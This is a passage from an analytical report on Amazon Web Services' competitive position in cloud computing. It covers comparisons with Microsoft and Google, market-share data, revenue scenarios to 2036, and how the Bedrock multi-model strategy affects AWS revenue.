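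The three companies' cloud figures also cover different things. Google Cloud's include office software as well as the cloud platform, and may include one-off payments for Google's AI chips. Microsoft publishes the profit of the larger division that contains Azure, but not of Azure itself. It also reports a broader figure called Microsoft Cloud, which had sales of $59.3 billion in the second quarter and grew by 27%. Comparing that figure with AWS makes Microsoft look larger and slower-growing, but Azure alone is smaller than AWS and growing faster.

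Profits are also hard to compare. Google Cloud's operating margin was 36% in the third quarter, close to AWS's, but Alphabet records much of the cost of training its Gemini models outside the cloud division, in a company-wide category that reached $5.4 billion in the first quarter. Charging that whole amount to Google Cloud would cut its third-quarter margin to about 19%. That would overstate its costs, since Gemini also serves Google's search engine and other products, but AWS's lead in profitability is still probably wider than reported.

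Backlogs of signed contracts favour AWS's rivals, though all three companies' backlogs rely heavily on AI labs. S&P Global's *Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft charge ahead on AI capacity build-outs* (2025) put AWS's backlog at $200 billion in September 2025 and Google Cloud's at $155 billion. By the following June, Google was ahead, and its backlog equalled about five years of sales at its current pace, compared with three at AWS. Microsoft's backlog grew by 84% in a year, or 25% excluding OpenAI.

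AWS's best hope of holding off its rivals is to build more capacity than they do. In May, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that no other provider would add as much capacity in 2025, 2026 or 2027. They expected Microsoft to fall well behind in 2027 because it had paused data-centre projects for about a year. They also argued that Google's own AI work would leave its cloud business too little capacity to grow as much as AWS, excluding hardware sales. Google Cloud's sales have since doubled in a year, so that last argument looks doubtful, although some of the growth may have come from chip sales.

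### Fifteen years of leadership, five of shrinking share

Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimates how much companies around the world spend on cloud infrastructure. The 2021 figures below come from DC Post MEA's *Cloud market grows by 37% worldwide*, and the later ones come from Haranas's *Cloud Market Share Q3* (2026).

| Third quarter of | Market | AWS | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
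| 2021 | $45bn | 33% | 20% | 10% |
| 2025 | about $108bn | 29% | 20% | 13% |
| 2026 | $168bn | 26% | 19% | 16% |

AWS lost four percentage points of market share over four years, then another three in one year. Its sales still roughly tripled between 2021 and 2026 because the market nearly quadrupled.

Some of the latest drop in AWS's share may come from how Synergy counts cloud spending. Anthropic entered its top ten for the first time, with 2% of the market, and OpenAI has about 1%. When Anthropic rents servers from AWS and then sells the use of its models, both sales could count as cloud spending. That would make the market look larger and AWS's share smaller, even if AWS had lost no business. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Growth Surge Continues in Q3* notes that the firm also changed how it counts Microsoft in 2024, so Microsoft's share may not have been as steady as it looks.

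Smaller competitors are growing quickly too. Oracle's share rose from 3% to 4% in a year, and its $638 billion backlog in the summer was larger than AWS's. SpaceX, which bought the AI lab xAI, has 3%, and CoreWeave, the best known of the "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips), has 2%. Synergy found that revenue from rented GPUs was growing by more than 200% a year in late 2025, according to TechInsights' *Cloud Market Growth Rate Rises Again in Q3; Biggest Ever Sequential Increase*.

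Many of these companies may struggle to make money. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects profitability to be a "huge challenge" for the newcomers and expects some to merge. According to Millward, Jassy told investors that a cloud provider that rents its capacity from neoclouds earns an operating margin about 35 percentage points lower than one with long leases. Jassy has an interest in saying so, but Oracle and CoreWeave have reported disappointing cloud profits. Weak competitors can still hurt AWS for several years by offering low prices until their money runs out.

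### Whether AWS can lose share and still reach $600 billion

AWS's total sales are about 27% of the market as Synergy measures it, slightly more than the 26% share Synergy reports, presumably because Synergy leaves out some of what AWS sells. For AWS to reach $600 billion at that 27% share, the market would have to grow to about $2.2 trillion a year, from a current annual rate of $672 billion.

Few forecasts look that far ahead. TechInsights' *Q2 Cloud Market Nears $100 Billion Milestone* reported that in mid-2025 Synergy expected the market to grow by more than 20% a year for five years. In July 2026, Jassy forecast that most IT spending will move to the cloud within 10 to 20 years. If that shift happens fairly quickly and total IT spending stays at $4 trillion, the market would be about $2.7 trillion in 2036. The table compares these forecasts, with assumptions added for the years after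 2030.

| How the market grows | Market in 2036 | Share needed for $600bn | Share needed for $1tn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% a year from mid-2025 to 2030, then 10% | $1.76tn | 34% | 57% |
| The same rates, but starting from the actual market in late 2026 | $2.47tn | 24% | 40% |
| Jassy's shift to the cloud, on the faster path | $2.66tn | 23% | 38% |
| 20% a year from mid-2025 to 2036 | $2.97tn | 20% | 34% |

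The first row is already out of date, because the market grew by 55% in the year to September 2026. In the other three rows, AWS could lose between three and seven percentage points of share and still reach $600 billion. But to reach $1 trillion it would have to gain share in every row, and it has been losing share for five years. To reach $1 trillion with its present 27% share, it would need a market of about $3.7 trillion, which would take growth of 18% a year for a decade.

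AWS's market share has shrunk by about 5% (not five percentage points) a year since 2021. If that continued, AWS would have about 17% of the market in 2036. For its sales to reach $600 billion, the market would have to reach $3.5 trillion, which would take growth of about 18% a year.

Forecasts of cloud market growth have been unreliable recently. Synergy Research Group's *AI Helps to Stabilize Quarterly Cloud Market Growth Rate* (2023) reported that the market was growing by 18% a year in late 2023. The growth rate has risen for 12 quarters in a row. If the market kept growing by 55% a year while AWS grew by 40%, AWS would meet Jassy's two-year projection, but its share would still fall to about 22% by 2028.

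### Whether customers will use several models

Jassy expects that no single AI model will dominate and that AWS will benefit as a result. In October, he told investors that six to eight models could each handle at least 95% of companies' work within two to three years. Some would be better at reasoning or writing software, and others would be faster or cheaper. He expects most customers to use several, often within one application. A bank's AI assistant might send simple questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. The bank would have good reason to buy both through one service, with one set of security controls and one bill.

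He compared this with the tools developers use to build AI. Many people once expected Google's TensorFlow to dominate, but PyTorch is now much more popular. The example shows that an early leader can lose its position, but not that customers will divide their work among several products, since PyTorch became dominant in turn.

Bedrock now offers a wide choice of models, and in the third quarter alone Amazon added ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI, SpaceXAI and Z.ai. If good models become interchangeable, their makers will have to compete on price, and more of what customers spend should go to the companies that run the models. Amazon is not entirely neutral, because it owns stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI and is building a leading model of its own, but unlike Google it doesn't yet have one to favour.

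Customers' behaviour so far gives Jassy less support. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in May that 80% to 90% or more of Bedrock's customers used Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models had only recently arrived, so that share may fall. Still, most customers seem to have come for Anthropic's models. Microsoft and Google sell Claude too, so a wide choice of models does little to set AWS apart from its two largest rivals.

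Relying on other companies' models also limits AWS's revenue. When a customer buys Claude through Bedrock, Anthropic is the seller and records the full price as revenue, while AWS receives a fee for the computing and a share of the sale. If those payments come to half the price, AWS records $50 when a company spends $100 on Claude through Bedrock. If the company spends $100 on Gemini through Google Cloud, Google records all $100 because it owns both the model and the data centre. AWS records nothing if the company buys directly from Anthropic and Anthropic runs the model in its own data centres.

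A company that owns both a good model and a large cloud can therefore earn more revenue from the same customer spending than AWS can. It also bears the cost of training the model, and it may lose customers if a competitor releases a better one. AWS avoids most of that risk, and selling other companies' models can be very profitable. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put Bedrock's operating margin at about 55%. But Jassy's forecast is about revenue, and if AWS keeps half of the price, customers would need to spend $200 billion a year on other companies' models for it to collect $100 billion.
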